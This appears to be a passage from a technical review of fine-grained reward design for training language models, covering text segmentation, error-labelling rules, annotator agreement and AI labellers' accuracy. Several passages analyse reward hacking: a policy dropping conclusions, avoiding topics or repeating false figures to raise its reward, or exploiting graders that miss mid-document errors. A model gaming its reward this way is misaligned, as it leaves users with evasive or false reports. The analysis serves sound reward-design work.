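1. The starting model reads each answer in the training data and calculates H at every position. Wherever H exceeds 1.75, a new segment begins.
2. A reward model scores each segment, and the answer's score is the average over its segments. Training raises the average of the answer that people preferred above the average of the other one, so nobody has to label a segment.
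3. During policy training, the reward model scores the segments of each new answer. Scores early in an answer have a different average and spread from scores near the end, so Yin and colleagues adjust each one for its position: (score − Mean(p)) / Std(p). Here *p* is the segment's number divided by the total number of segments, and both Mean and Std are straight lines in log *p*, fitted to earlier data.
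4. Each token in a segment receives an equal share of the adjusted score, and PPO trains the policy on these shares.

The adjustment in the third step also limits how much the policy gains by writing more segments, because an average segment now receives a reward of about zero.

On S2, the model might be unsure both whether debt rose or fell and by what amount to report it. The cuts would then give "Net debt", "fell to $" and "18m". That would suit factual errors well, since the last segment contains little besides the mistake. However, if the model confidently misreads the accounts, entropy at the figure is low and the method would make no cut there.

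Yin and colleagues tested the method on Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure how often a GPT-4 judge rates the policy's answer above a reference answer, and MT-Bench scores answers out of ten. The AlpacaEval percentages below are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
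|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9% | 1,473 | 25.1% | 7.33 |
| Whole output | 27.1% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| Part-sentence | 25.6% | 2,626 | 32.8% | 7.51 |
| Uncertainty segment | 31.1% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.8% | 1,940 | 27.2% | 7.58 |

Yin and colleagues call the part-sentence row "sentence", but their splitter also cuts at commas, colons and semicolons, so the experiment doesn't test whole sentences. The uncertainty segments did best on all three benchmarks. They also led on two other models, although their AlpacaEval lead over tokens shrank to 1.3 points with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. The trained policies' answers on Arena-Hard averaged 500 to 700 tokens, several times as long as those in Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment.

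Other settings affected the score more than the choice of unit did. The uncertainty method scored 19.6% on AlpacaEval without the adjustment for position, and 17.3% with one fixed average and spread for all segments. Each change lowered the score by more than 11 points, while the uncertainty segments and the other units differed by only 3 to 6 points. Yin and colleagues report tuning the alternatives fairly, but a better adjustment for one of them could change the ranking.

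Placing the segment's whole score on its last token, as Wu and colleagues do, gave 26.0% and longer answers. Repeating the full score at every token gave 26.3% and much shorter answers. When a holistic reward model scored the segments, the policy fell to 14.4%, below its level before training. This fits Nikulkov's finding that holistic models judge unfinished text poorly.

The cutoff also needs tuning. At 1.5, the segments were shorter and the policy was weaker. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 worked much better and gave segments of 10 to 22 tokens on average.

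### Splitting long reasoning

Entropy can be high even when no new idea is starting, for example when a model gives similar probabilities to "large" and "big" and either word would lead to the same sentence. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness and build segments by merging instead. They first split the text into many small pieces at simple markers such as line breaks, then repeatedly merge the two neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until the number of pieces falls to a chosen limit. This joins predictable passages together and keeps passages where the model had real choices separate.

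Yin and colleagues' method leaves the number of segments to the text, whereas this one lets the developer set it. The number matters because each segment adds a calculation. After every segment, Ielanskyi and colleagues measure how probable the policy now finds the correct answer and a reference solution:

credit = change in P(correct answer) + change in P(reference solution)

The credits are scaled so that the total reward for the output stays the same. The policy doesn't have to generate any extra text, but training still took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as ordinary GRPO.

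They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with outputs of up to 25,000 tokens. Their method raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 69.2% to 90.8%, while GRPO reached 85.0%. It also did better than GRPO on the 2026 problems, with 47.5% against 44.2%, but GRPO did better on the 2025 problems, with 60.0% against 58.3%. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions across two papers, so small gaps mean little even with eight attempts per question. Because GRPO uses no segments, the comparison tests the whole method and doesn't show that merging by entropy beats cutting at line breaks.

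### Paragraphs in long reports

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the paragraph as the segment for text of several pages. The policy works from an outline and writes eight versions of the next paragraph, all continuing the same earlier text. A Gemini model scores each version from 0 to 5 on three points: whether it matches its section title and the outline, is coherent with the text before it, and addresses the question. The average is the reward, and GRPO compares the eight versions with each other. Unlike SD-GRPO, this method doesn't require complete outputs to divide into matching parts.

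Xu and colleagues varied the number of segments per report with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and measured report quality on DeepResearch Bench, which scores long research reports out of 100.

| Segments per report | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 34.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 | 33.2 | 33.6 |

They say the score peaks because a few large segments leave the rewards too sparse, while many small ones make the document less coherent. Another possible explanation is that the outlines in their training data had three to six chapters, so eight or ten segments would have split some chapters. The exact peak is uncertain, because their main result for the same model was 35.6, lower than the score for six segments here.

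Large units are also harder to grade. *Long-form RewardBench (2026)*, a test of more than 20 reward models on long answers, found that their performance varied with the length of the answer and the position of the error in it.

### Turning marked spans into segment labels

Under the overlap rule, how much text one mark labels as faulty depends on the unit. Suppose S2 has eight tokens ("Net", "debt", "fell", "to", "$", "18", "m" and the full stop) and an annotator marks "$18m".

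| Unit | Faulty text | Correct text with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "$", "18", "m" | "$", "m" |
| Sentence | All of S2 | "Net debt" and possibly "fell to" |
| Paragraph | The whole memo | S1, S5 and the true but irrelevant S3 |

At token level, the penalty falls almost entirely on the mistake. At sentence level, training also makes the words "Net debt" less likely. Other memos with correct debt figures should offset most of that, but if the policy misreads debt more often than other figures, it can raise its reward by writing about debt less. At paragraph level, the label would be the same if S2 were the only false sentence, so correcting S4 and S6 would not raise the reward.

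Coarser labels tolerate careless marking better. For example, a sentence might say that net debt fell and give the wrong figure, when debt actually rose from $25m last year to $28m. If an annotator marks only the figure as an error, the token labels will treat "fell" as correct, but the sentence label will still be right.

Long spans cause the opposite problem. Suppose an annotator sees that the argument about the covenant has gone wrong and marks everything from "therefore" in S4 to the end of S6. The overlap rule then labels S5 as faulty too, although the covenant limit it states is correct.

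A developer could instead require that a span cover more than half of a segment. S5 would still count as faulty, and S2 would now count as clean, because only three of its eight tokens are marked. This rule might suit irrelevance, which tends to fill a whole clause, but it misses short factual errors. Labelling only the segment where a span begins would keep S5 from counting as faulty, but S6 would also count as clean despite its false verdict. Marking separate, tight spans for S4 and S6 avoids the problem.

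The original spans are also worth storing because a developer can use them to produce new labels for a different unit, or for uncertainty segments after a change of model. Sentence labels alone don't show where in the sentence the error is.

### Omissions and contradictions

Comparing whole answers, as Wu and colleagues do for omissions, teaches the policy to include more of the source but not where a particular fact belongs. An outline can narrow down where a missing fact should go. If the outline has a heading for the loan's main terms, a grader like Xu and colleagues' could take points from the paragraph under it for leaving out the maturity date. The outline would not help place facts that it also leaves out.

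A contradiction involves at least two sentences, and the error may be in either. Suppose the memo had a seventh sentence, S7, that correctly gives net debt as $28m. A grader with the accounts can label S2 false and S7 true, but a grader without them can tell only that the two sentences disagree. Labelling both as faulty penalises the correct figure along with the false one, while labelling only the later sentence teaches the policy to stay consistent with whatever it wrote first.

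Like the second rule, Xu and colleagues' coherence score compares each paragraph with the text before it. If these sentences stood in separate paragraphs, the score would penalise the correct $28m in S7 and reward "The borrower complies" in S6, which follows from the earlier figures. When Xu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model without the coherence score, its overall result fell from 38.8 to 36.0. This drop is weak evidence about contradictions in particular, because the score also covers logical flow and removing either of the other two scores caused a similar drop.

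### Repeated and inherited errors

A repeated sentence can be true and relevant, and be a fault only because it appeared earlier. The natural rule is to label the later copy, which requires a grader that reads the preceding text. In one example from Yin and colleagues, an answer about earthquakes repeats a sentence several times. Their segment-level reward model gave the repeats low scores, while a token-level model still gave high scores to some tokens in them. This single example illustrates a difference between the models but doesn't measure it.

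If a report misreads a figure as "$18m" and repeats it in the summary, main text and closing table, penalising every copy triples the penalty for one misreading. The policy could reduce that penalty by stating the figure less often. Penalising only the first copy avoids this, provided that the others count as neutral. If they count as clean, the policy earns a reward for repeating a false figure.

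The same choice arises with the inherited errors in S4 and S6.

| Labelling rule | S2 | S4 | S6 | Lesson for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise every false sentence | −1 | −1 | −1 | Avoid false statements, including conclusions from doubtful figures |
| Penalise only the root | −1 | 0 | 0 | Read the accounts correctly |
| Score the whole memo | – | – | – | Memos like this one are poor |

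Penalising every false sentence is easiest for annotators, who only have to compare each sentence with the sources. But the policy can remove two of the three penalties by deleting S4 and S6, which leaves the wrong debt figure in place and gives the bank no verdict. In a long report, 20 later sentences might rely on one misread figure, and each would add to the penalty. The rule also hides new mistakes. If S4 gave the ratio as 1.2 times, it would contain an arithmetic error of its own, but its label would stay the same.

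Penalising only the root shows the policy which step went wrong and does not penalise sound reasoning. Annotators need more skill, because they have to trace S6 back through S4 to S2. Sometimes the earlier step is not in the text. If the memo had gone straight to the ratio without stating net debt, S4 would be the root. When S2 is the root, S4 and S6 must again be neutral, or the policy earns a reward for telling the bank that a borrower in breach complies. The rule also treats S2 as an ordinary wrong figure. A developer can correct for that by giving S2 the severity of its worst consequence, which here is critical.

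A whole-memo score avoids the tracing but also penalises S1 and S5. It works best alongside segment labels, for damage that nobody can assign to one place.

One way to keep these options open is to ask annotators whether the sources support each sentence and, separately, whether it follows from the text before it. S4 fails the first test and passes the second. With a ratio of 1.2 times, it would fail both. If the policy had written in S6 that the borrower was in breach, the sentence would be true but would not follow from the memo's own figures, which would suggest that the policy was right by accident. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared labelling rules for inherited errors, so the case for any rule rests on argument.

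Some reward methods assign credit without labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues base credit on changes in the probability of the correct answer. That probability should drop most at "$18m", as with Nikulkov's reward model, so most of the penalty falls on the root error. The method requires a reference answer, which a bank may not have for a new borrower.

Xu and colleagues' method has the opposite effect but, like SD-GRPO, does not penalize an error for the false conclusions it causes in later paragraphs. They treat the rewards of all other paragraphs as interference. That is reasonable for earlier paragraphs, which the current one cannot change, but not for later ones.

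## How far human annotators agree

Wu and colleagues chose sentences and part-sentences as their units because annotators agreed on those more often than on exact spans. Agreement also limits what a reward model can learn, because if two careful annotators label the same output differently, some of the training labels must be wrong or a matter of taste. Published agreement figures range from 92% to almost none, and much of that range comes from how researchers defined agreement.

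### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of sentences to which two annotators give the same label. It looks high whenever errors are rare. If two annotators checked the same 100 sentences for factual errors and each marked ten at random, they would still agree on about 82, nearly all of them sentences that neither had marked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

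Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator marks a share *b* of the sentences as containing errors, p_e = b² + (1 − b)². Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

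Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, and negative when they disagree systematically. It also works with several annotators, missing labels and numerical scores, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. By convention, an alpha below 0.667 is too low to support even tentative conclusions, but Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, doubt that this threshold is realistic for marking errors in translations. Chance-corrected measures also tend to be low when one label is rare, as *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) notes, citing earlier work.

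Kappa and the ordinary form of alpha need fixed units, but annotators who mark free spans decide both whether there is an error and where it starts and ends. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this a unitizing task and uses a version of alpha that compares stretches of text.

Most span studies report F1 instead. One annotator's marks serve as the reference. Precision is the share of the other annotator's marks that match the reference, recall is the share of reference marks that the other annotator found, and

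F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match. If one analyst marks "$18m" in S2 of the loan memo and the other marks "Net debt fell to $18m", they agree under a rule that accepts overlapping spans but disagree under one that requires identical spans.

| What must match | Agreement on S2 |
|---|---|
| Exact span | F1 = 0 |
| Characters | F1 = 0.32 (4 characters shared, out of 4 and 21) |
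| Any overlap | F1 = 1 |
| Sentence label | Full agreement |

F1 does not correct for chance agreement. For example, an annotator who marked a whole memo as one span would overlap with every error anyone else found.

### Two studies of model-written answers

Wu and colleagues had two annotators label each of 300 answers. The table shows how often the two gave the same label. The shares of faulty units come from the full dataset, and the kappas are estimates based on those shares and the agreement rates.

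| Fault | Unit | Raw agreement | Faulty units | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition, incoherence | Part-sentence | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| False or unverifiable statement | Sentence | 92% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

The 0.82 may be too high. The 32% leaves out sentences that annotators marked only as irrelevant, and if the 92% includes them, the true share of faulty sentences is lower. If only 10% of sentences were false, as might happen with a better policy, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.56. Out of every 100 sentences, both annotators would mark the same six, and each would mark four that the other had passed. A developer who keeps reporting raw agreement as the policy improves could miss the drop in kappa.

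The annotation conditions also made agreement easier. The answers were short, and annotators could consult a human-written reference answer. To mark a statement as inconsistent with the sources, they had to enter the passage and sentence that contradicted it. Wu and colleagues paid about $1.65 per answer, or $16.50 an hour. Their factual and relevance models matched the human labels less often than a second human did, so disagreement between annotators was probably not what limited those models most.

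*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports far less agreement. Four annotators read pairs of answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had written to deliberately difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. They highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list and chose the better answer. On the 100 items that everyone labelled, Fleiss' kappa was 0.47 for the choice of answer, and agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible.

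The task made exact matches unlikely. Annotators chose from 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one, and ticked 3.8 per span on average. Several reasons were matters of taste, such as an unexpected tone or disagreeing with the text. The highlights were also long, averaging roughly 80 words (about 115,000 words in 1,448 spans), and two people will rarely start and end a highlight of that length at the same words. Wu and colleagues used tighter spans, each meant to cover a single piece of information.

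Marking the spans took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers with the full procedure, 9% more than the 419 seconds they spent when they only chose the better answer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two long answers already requires close reading, so writing down the reasons adds little time. The difference could be larger for a financial report, because a reader can prefer one report to another without checking every figure against the accounts.

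### Experts and professional translators

Annotators who know the subject can still disagree. For the HaluQuestQA dataset, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited three people with relevant degrees for each of seven subjects. These experts compared human and GPT-4 answers, which averaged 100 words, to 698 questions from Reddit. They marked five types of fault: misconceptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevance, incompleteness, and unhelpful references or examples.

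Experts' agreement on which answer was better averaged an alpha of 0.36, with 0.59 in law, 0.52 in history and 0.01 in physics. Sachdeva and colleagues calculated these figures on about 15% of the data, or some 15 questions per subject, so the ranking of subjects is rough. Raw agreement in physics was also low, so the measure itself doesn't explain the result. Physicists preferred the GPT-4 answer 67% of the time, and with that split an alpha of 0.01 corresponds to raw agreement of about 56%, compared with about 89% in law. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of finding small errors. The figures cover only overall preference, so they don't directly measure agreement on spans.

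Professional translators provide the best evidence on span agreement, because WMT has them mark errors in the same translations over several independent rounds. Almaghout and colleagues calculated F1 between rounds for English–German and Chinese–English translations from 2023, mostly of long passages.

| What must match | F1 between annotators |
|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 |
| Characters | 0.43 |
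| Overlap, both major | 0.45 |
| Overlap, both minor | 0.33 |
| Overlap, both mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Overlap, both omission | 0.36 |
| Overlap, both awkward style | 0.19 |
| Overlap, both inconsistency | 0.08 |

Annotators agree more often on major errors than on minor ones, which helps a reward that weights errors by severity. The F1 for inconsistency is more worrying for long documents, because finding an inconsistency requires remembering what the text said pages earlier, while a mistranslated word can be spotted within one sentence. Inconsistency is also a rare label, so a few missed cases can sharply lower its F1.

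Results for summaries are similar. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of annotators marked 176 and 154 errors in the same texts. The F1 between the groups was 0.34 when spans only had to overlap and 0.20 when the error type also had to match, so the groups chose different types for roughly four in ten of the errors they both found.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) removed error types in *Error Span Annotation*. Under their protocol, ESA, annotators mark each error as minor or major, with a special tag for omissions, then score the passage from 0 to 100. Annotators took 34 seconds per passage with ESA, compared with 49 for full MQM marking. MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage of ESA annotators, so a passage cost almost three times as much under MQM.

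Annotators agreed more often under ESA than under MQM. The fairer comparison is between each annotator's own work before and after a gap of two months, where agreement was 69.6% under ESA and 61.9% under MQM. The difference was larger between groups of annotators. When one group had found an error in a passage, the other group also found one in 66.6% of cases under ESA and 40.1% under MQM. But the ESA groups used the same software, while Kocmi and colleagues compared their MQM group with earlier WMT annotators who had used different software and seen the translations in a different order. The earlier annotators had marked 3.4 errors per passage, compared with 0.5 for the newer MQM group.

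Those percentages measure only whether an annotator marked something in the same passage. When MQM specialists repeated their own annotations, they marked an overlapping span in 29% of cases, and an overlapping span with the same severity and type in 12%.

When Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, MQM annotators marked the nonsense 76% of the time and ESA annotators 56%. ESA annotators often lowered the passage's score without marking the fault. That is enough to rank translation systems, but it gives a segment-level reward model training data in which nonsense is labeled "no error".

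### Omission or disagreement

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that low agreement on spans doesn't mean annotators actively disagreed. Their instructions set no number of spans, so an annotator could leave out many faults they would accept if shown them. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore treat the variation as extra information about what people want.

Why annotators disagree affects how a developer should use the labels. If annotators mainly overlook errors, their marks are reliable, but many of the sentences that the overlap rule labels "no error" contain one. If annotators have different standards, the marks are unreliable too.

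Annotators can have very low agreement just because they miss errors. Suppose each annotator finds every real error with probability *q*, independently of the others, and marks nothing else. F1 for overlapping spans is then about *q*. Two annotators could therefore score 0.5 because each finds only half the errors, even if they would agree on every one. Differences in thoroughness lower the score further. The three annotators in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) marked an average of 3.1, 4.8 and 10.2 spans per text. F1 between the least and most thorough could not have exceeded 0.46, even if every span the former marked had matched one from the latter.

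To separate the two explanations, annotators would need to review each other's spans and accept or reject each one. Some spans should be deliberately wrong, to measure how often annotators accept them anyway. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) came close to this test in *MQM Re-Annotation*. Professional translators reviewed existing marks on news translations without knowing where the marks came from. They could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. The results cover two language pairs.

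| Reviewer's action | Own earlier marks | Another translator's marks | Planted false marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81–83% | 62–67% | 13–25% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% | 4–5% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 71–82% |
| Added, relative to existing marks | 30–41% | 55–59% | – |

Much of the disagreement clearly arises because annotators miss errors. Translators who reviewed their own annotations found another three or four errors for every ten they had marked. Kocmi and colleagues' annotators also passed over nonsense that nobody would defend as a good translation, which suggests that they missed it rather than judged it acceptable.

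Reviewers deleted more than a fifth of other people's marks, and they probably disagreed with more. They deleted only 71% to 82% of the marks planted on random words. If they were equally lenient towards real marks they disagreed with, they disagreed with about 30% of all real marks by other people. Even 30% may be low, because a mark on random words should be easier to reject than a plausible complaint. Much of the leniency came from a few reviewers. One kept 79% of the planted marks, while the median reviewer kept 9% in one language pair and 14% in the other.

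Missed errors also cannot fully explain the disagreement in Kocmi and colleagues' data. The WMT annotators had marked more than six times as many errors as the newer MQM group. If the newer group had merely overlooked errors, nearly all of its marks should have overlapped with WMT's. Kocmi and colleagues report that WMT's marks covered 89% of the newer group's, but they counted every passage without marks as fully covered. Counted error by error, the overlap was only 50%.

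Translators mark errors professionally and have detailed guidelines. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators judged style and usefulness as well as facts, so disagreement may explain more of the variation between them. Riley and colleagues' test is also incomplete, because nobody asked the first translators whether they accepted the errors that reviewers added.

### Ways to improve agreement

Using fewer error types removes disputes over classification. Wu and colleagues' annotators chose among five types of span error, which the researchers then merged into two. Merging doesn't affect the reward if it treats the merged types alike, but a developer who merges all types, as in ESA, can no longer weight false statements and irrelevance separately. Little evidence suggests that fewer types help people agree on where errors are. Almaghout and colleagues found an overlap F1 of 0.45 for WMT's 2025 ESA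 data, below the 0.51 for MQM, though the ESA data covered more languages and different texts.

Clear rules may help annotators agree more than short lists do. In the same ESA data, alpha for scores of Egyptian Arabic translations exceeded 0.90. About 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and annotators had instructions to score anything in the wrong variety as zero. A bank could write similar rules for its memos, such as treating any covenant verdict that contradicts the accounts as a critical error.

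Wu and colleagues' results strongly support larger units, but part of the gain in agreement is artificial. If one analyst objects to the "12%" in S1 and another to the "$50m", their sentence labels agree even though they found different errors. Sentences also don't fit every fault. Sachdeva and colleagues report that 35% of their experts' spans were phrases, 40% were sentences and 25% ran over several sentences. Units can also be too large, because almost every long passage contains something to criticise. In the 2023 translations, F1 for identifying error-free passages was only 0.10.

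Qualification tests are common, but these studies offer little evidence of how much they help. Wu and colleagues had candidates label five examples, reviewed about 70 submissions and kept 15 people, then kept checking their work and giving feedback. Sachdeva and colleagues chose their experts after a pilot of ten examples each. Neither study shows how unscreened annotators would have done. Experience alone is not enough, since two groups of MQM professionals differed more than sixfold in how many errors they marked. Testing candidates on planted errors would be better than selecting them by experience, because it exposes annotators who overlook errors and reviewers who accept everything.

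Having a second annotator review the first one's work is the method of raising agreement with the best direct evidence. Riley and colleagues compared separate groups of translators before and after review, so the groups could not have influenced each other. Character F1 between the groups rose from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39. The gain is modest, and review means paying for another round of expert work. Almaghout and colleagues cite research in which translators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. This costs less than review if the developer is already collecting preferences.

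Adjudication, in which another person settles the differences, has a weaker record. Sachdeva and colleagues checked their experts' spans and explanations by hand after annotation. This can remove obvious mistakes, but agreement after such a check partly reflects the checker's own standards. How the labels are combined also matters. Suppose three annotators each independently find half of the errors and mark nothing else. Keeping only the errors that at least two of them marked would recover 50%, the same as a single annotator, while keeping every error that anyone marked would recover about 88%. Real annotators also make marks that others reject, so an adjudicator should start from the combined list and check each item against the sources, including those that only one person marked.

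## How well AI labellers match human labels

People who mark errors carefully work slowly and still miss many, so developers have good reason to use an AI labeller. In recent tests, AI labellers found most of the errors people had marked. They also flagged a lot of text people had accepted, and this problem grows as the policy improves and real errors become rarer.

### Prompted and fine-tuned labellers

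A developer can prompt a general language model to list errors, or fine-tune a model on spans that people have marked. An early example of prompting is AutoMQM, which Fernandes and colleagues used in 2023 to list errors in translations. Their model, Google's PaLM 2, needed a few worked examples in the prompt. Without them, its lists were uninformative or hard for a program to read.

When Fernandes and colleagues asked models for a score from 0 to 100, the models nearly always gave one of a few numbers, such as 50, 90 or 95. Adding one example with a score of 79 made 79 the most common answer. When scores were instead computed from the errors the models listed, they were spread much more like those of human annotators. *Long-form RewardBench* reports a similar weakness in direct scoring of long answers. GPT-4o identified the best answer 60.9% of the time when it saw the candidates together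 and 41.1% when it scored each one separately, largely because it gave different answers the same score.

AutoMQM's spans were less precise. PaLM 2 marked more than half of the words in major errors, but it also marked much text that was acceptable. The larger version's spans averaged about five words, compared with two for human annotators. In the loan memo, this would be like marking "Net debt fell to $18m" when only "$18m" is wrong.

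*XCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes XLM-R, a multilingual model that encodes text but doesn't generate it. An added layer labels each word piece of a translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. The loss for each word piece is the same −log *p* that Wu and colleagues used for sentences, multiplied by a weight for its label. Most words in a translation are correct, so with equal weights a model could achieve a low loss by labelling everything correct. After labelling, XCOMET merges neighbouring faulty pieces into one span and gives it the most severe of their labels.

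The training data contained about a million translations with an overall score and 176,000 with marked errors. Critical errors were scarce, so Guerreiro and colleagues made some by swapping in unrelated sentences or repeating a phrase up to ten times. The resulting labeller gives the location and severity of each error but not its type. A bank that wanted this labeller to flag irrelevance would have to collect new marks, but with a prompted labeller the bank could start by rewriting the prompt.

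### Results across tasks

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven detectors of hallucination (false or unsupported text). They combined six human-labelled datasets into a set of 6,461 texts covering six tasks. The texts average 97 words, and 38% come from a 2021 dataset in which older models wrote much of the text.

The table gives span F1, which measures overlap with human marks, for five of the seven detectors. The other two label only whole sentences. RAGTruth is a dataset of answers, summaries and descriptions that language models wrote from supplied sources.

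| Detector | Questions with sources | Data-to-text | Summaries | Translation | Biographies | Open questions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.518 |
| LettuceDetect, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.541 | 0.382 | 0.198 | 0.324 | 0.482 |
| FAVA, fine-tuned on planted errors | 0.696 | 0.243 | 0.376 | 0.411 | 0.244 | 0.319 | 0.381 |
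| PsiloQA, fine-tuned on GPT-4o's marks | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.359 | 0.216 | 0.363 | 0.338 | 0.239 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.525 | 0.402 | 0.498 |
| *Share of words that people marked* | 4% | 4% | 29% | 14% | 23% | 21% | |

The fine-tuned Llama 2 has the highest mean score, but its best results are on RAGTruth's own texts. On summaries, which come from three datasets, it scored 0.835 on RAGTruth's and 0.323 and 0.357 on the other two sets. GPT-5-mini's scores, which Huang and Lane obtained by giving the model only instructions, varied least from task to task.

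Fine-tuned detectors mislabel text partly because they tend to flag errors about as often as they occurred in their training data. Errors are rare in RAGTruth's summaries, and the detector trained on them flagged too few errors in other summaries. The detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training answers contained an error, flagged too much, and its F1 was only 0.072 on answers where 4% of the words were wrong. A labeller trained on the outputs of an early, error-prone policy will probably raise similar false alarms once the policy improves.

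The high scores on questions with sources should also be treated with caution. Huang and Lane report F1 even for answers without errors, so a detector presumably scores 1 on such an answer by marking nothing. This would favour detectors that rarely mark anything wherever errors are rare. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model, rarely marked anything when prompted without step-by-step reasoning, and its F1 on answers with errors was 0.28. Yet it scored 0.670 on questions with sources, higher than GPT-5-mini.

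Reasoning before answering helped every prompted model. It raised GPT-5-mini's mean from 0.425 to 0.498. It also raised Qwen3-4B's F1 on clean answers from 0.13 to 0.67, mostly by removing false alarms. Using sentences as the unit helped too, though part of that gain is artificial, as it is for human annotators. GPT-5-mini's mean by sentence was 0.691, the best of the seven detectors.

### Who is wrong when an AI labeller misses a mark?

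GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 human-marked spans in SHAM-Bench (74.9%). Huang and Lane then had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 missed spans, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. The rest were mainly overstated claims (14%), unsupported details (11%) and facts credited to the wrong source or person (7%).

If GPT-5.4's judgments were correct, about 16% of all the human marks were mistakes, and GPT-5-mini found 89% of the valid ones. That rate of human mistakes is possible, since professional translators in a study by Riley and colleagues deleted 21% to 25% of each other's marks when reviewing them.

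But nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications, and Huang and Lane call the percentages approximate. The category of labelling error was also broad, covering acceptable paraphrases, modest inferences and duplicate marks. If one OpenAI model misses a subtle error, another may also classify the text as acceptable. GPT-5.4 reviewed only the missed spans, so we can't tell how many detected spans it would also have classified as labelling errors. A fairer check would be a blind human review like Riley and colleagues', covering both missed and detected spans.

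GPT-5.4's record as a labeller is another reason for doubt. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, had language models plant errors in Wikipedia passages and factual answers, then asked 14 models to find them without access to sources. An answer of "uncertain" counted as half right in the accuracy column.

| Model, English texts | Accuracy in telling faulty from clean texts | Span F1 |
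|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 24% |

GPT-5.4 should do better with sources to check, as web search improved results for the five Qwen3 models that Qiu and colleagues tested with it. Even so, a model that often fails to locate a planted error may not reliably judge whether an annotator's mark is right. These scores also have no human score for comparison, and another language model decided whether each answer matched the planted span.

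In the same study, models that made fewer factual errors in their own writing also tended to locate errors better, which suggests that a labeller will miss errors it would be likely to make itself. A labeller could therefore miss the errors of a policy built from the same base model. Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 5,000 pairs of clean and faulty examples. Both improved on the benchmark's own test and on Chinese texts from elsewhere, but got worse on outside English texts and on records of AI agents at work.

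Each of those agent records lists the steps an AI system took to complete a task, and in the faulty ones a model had to name the step with the first error. The best model was right 76% of the time in English and 68% in Chinese. An AI labeller would face a similar task with inherited errors, such as when tracing the loan memo's false verdict in S6 back to the debt figure in S2. A developer who penalises only root errors should therefore expect a sizeable share of penalties to land on the wrong sentence.

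### Position and length

These texts are mostly short, while the errors that matter in a professional document may be several pages in. *Long-form RewardBench* includes a test of whether graders catch such errors. Gemini 2.5 answered 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then made two copies of each answer, inserting a false or harmful statement in one and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. A grader passed if it preferred the copy without the false or harmful statement. Varying the position of the insertion produced 7,200 pairs.

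The researchers tested GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that gives each answer a single score. GPT-4o did well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as they grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. The Skywork model was much less sensitive to length, but it did better when the error was near the end. The researchers suggest that its training data explains this effect of position. Both answers in a training pair follow the same prompt, so the differences the model learns from come late in the text.

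Both graders date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. They also judged whole answers. A labeller that checks one sentence at a time against the accounts avoids some of the difficulty, but it can't detect a contradiction between page 2 and page 9. A policy trained against a grader that overlooks the middle of a document isn't penalised for errors there. A developer can measure this before training by planting errors at different points in the kind of document the policy will write.

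### False alarms when errors are rare

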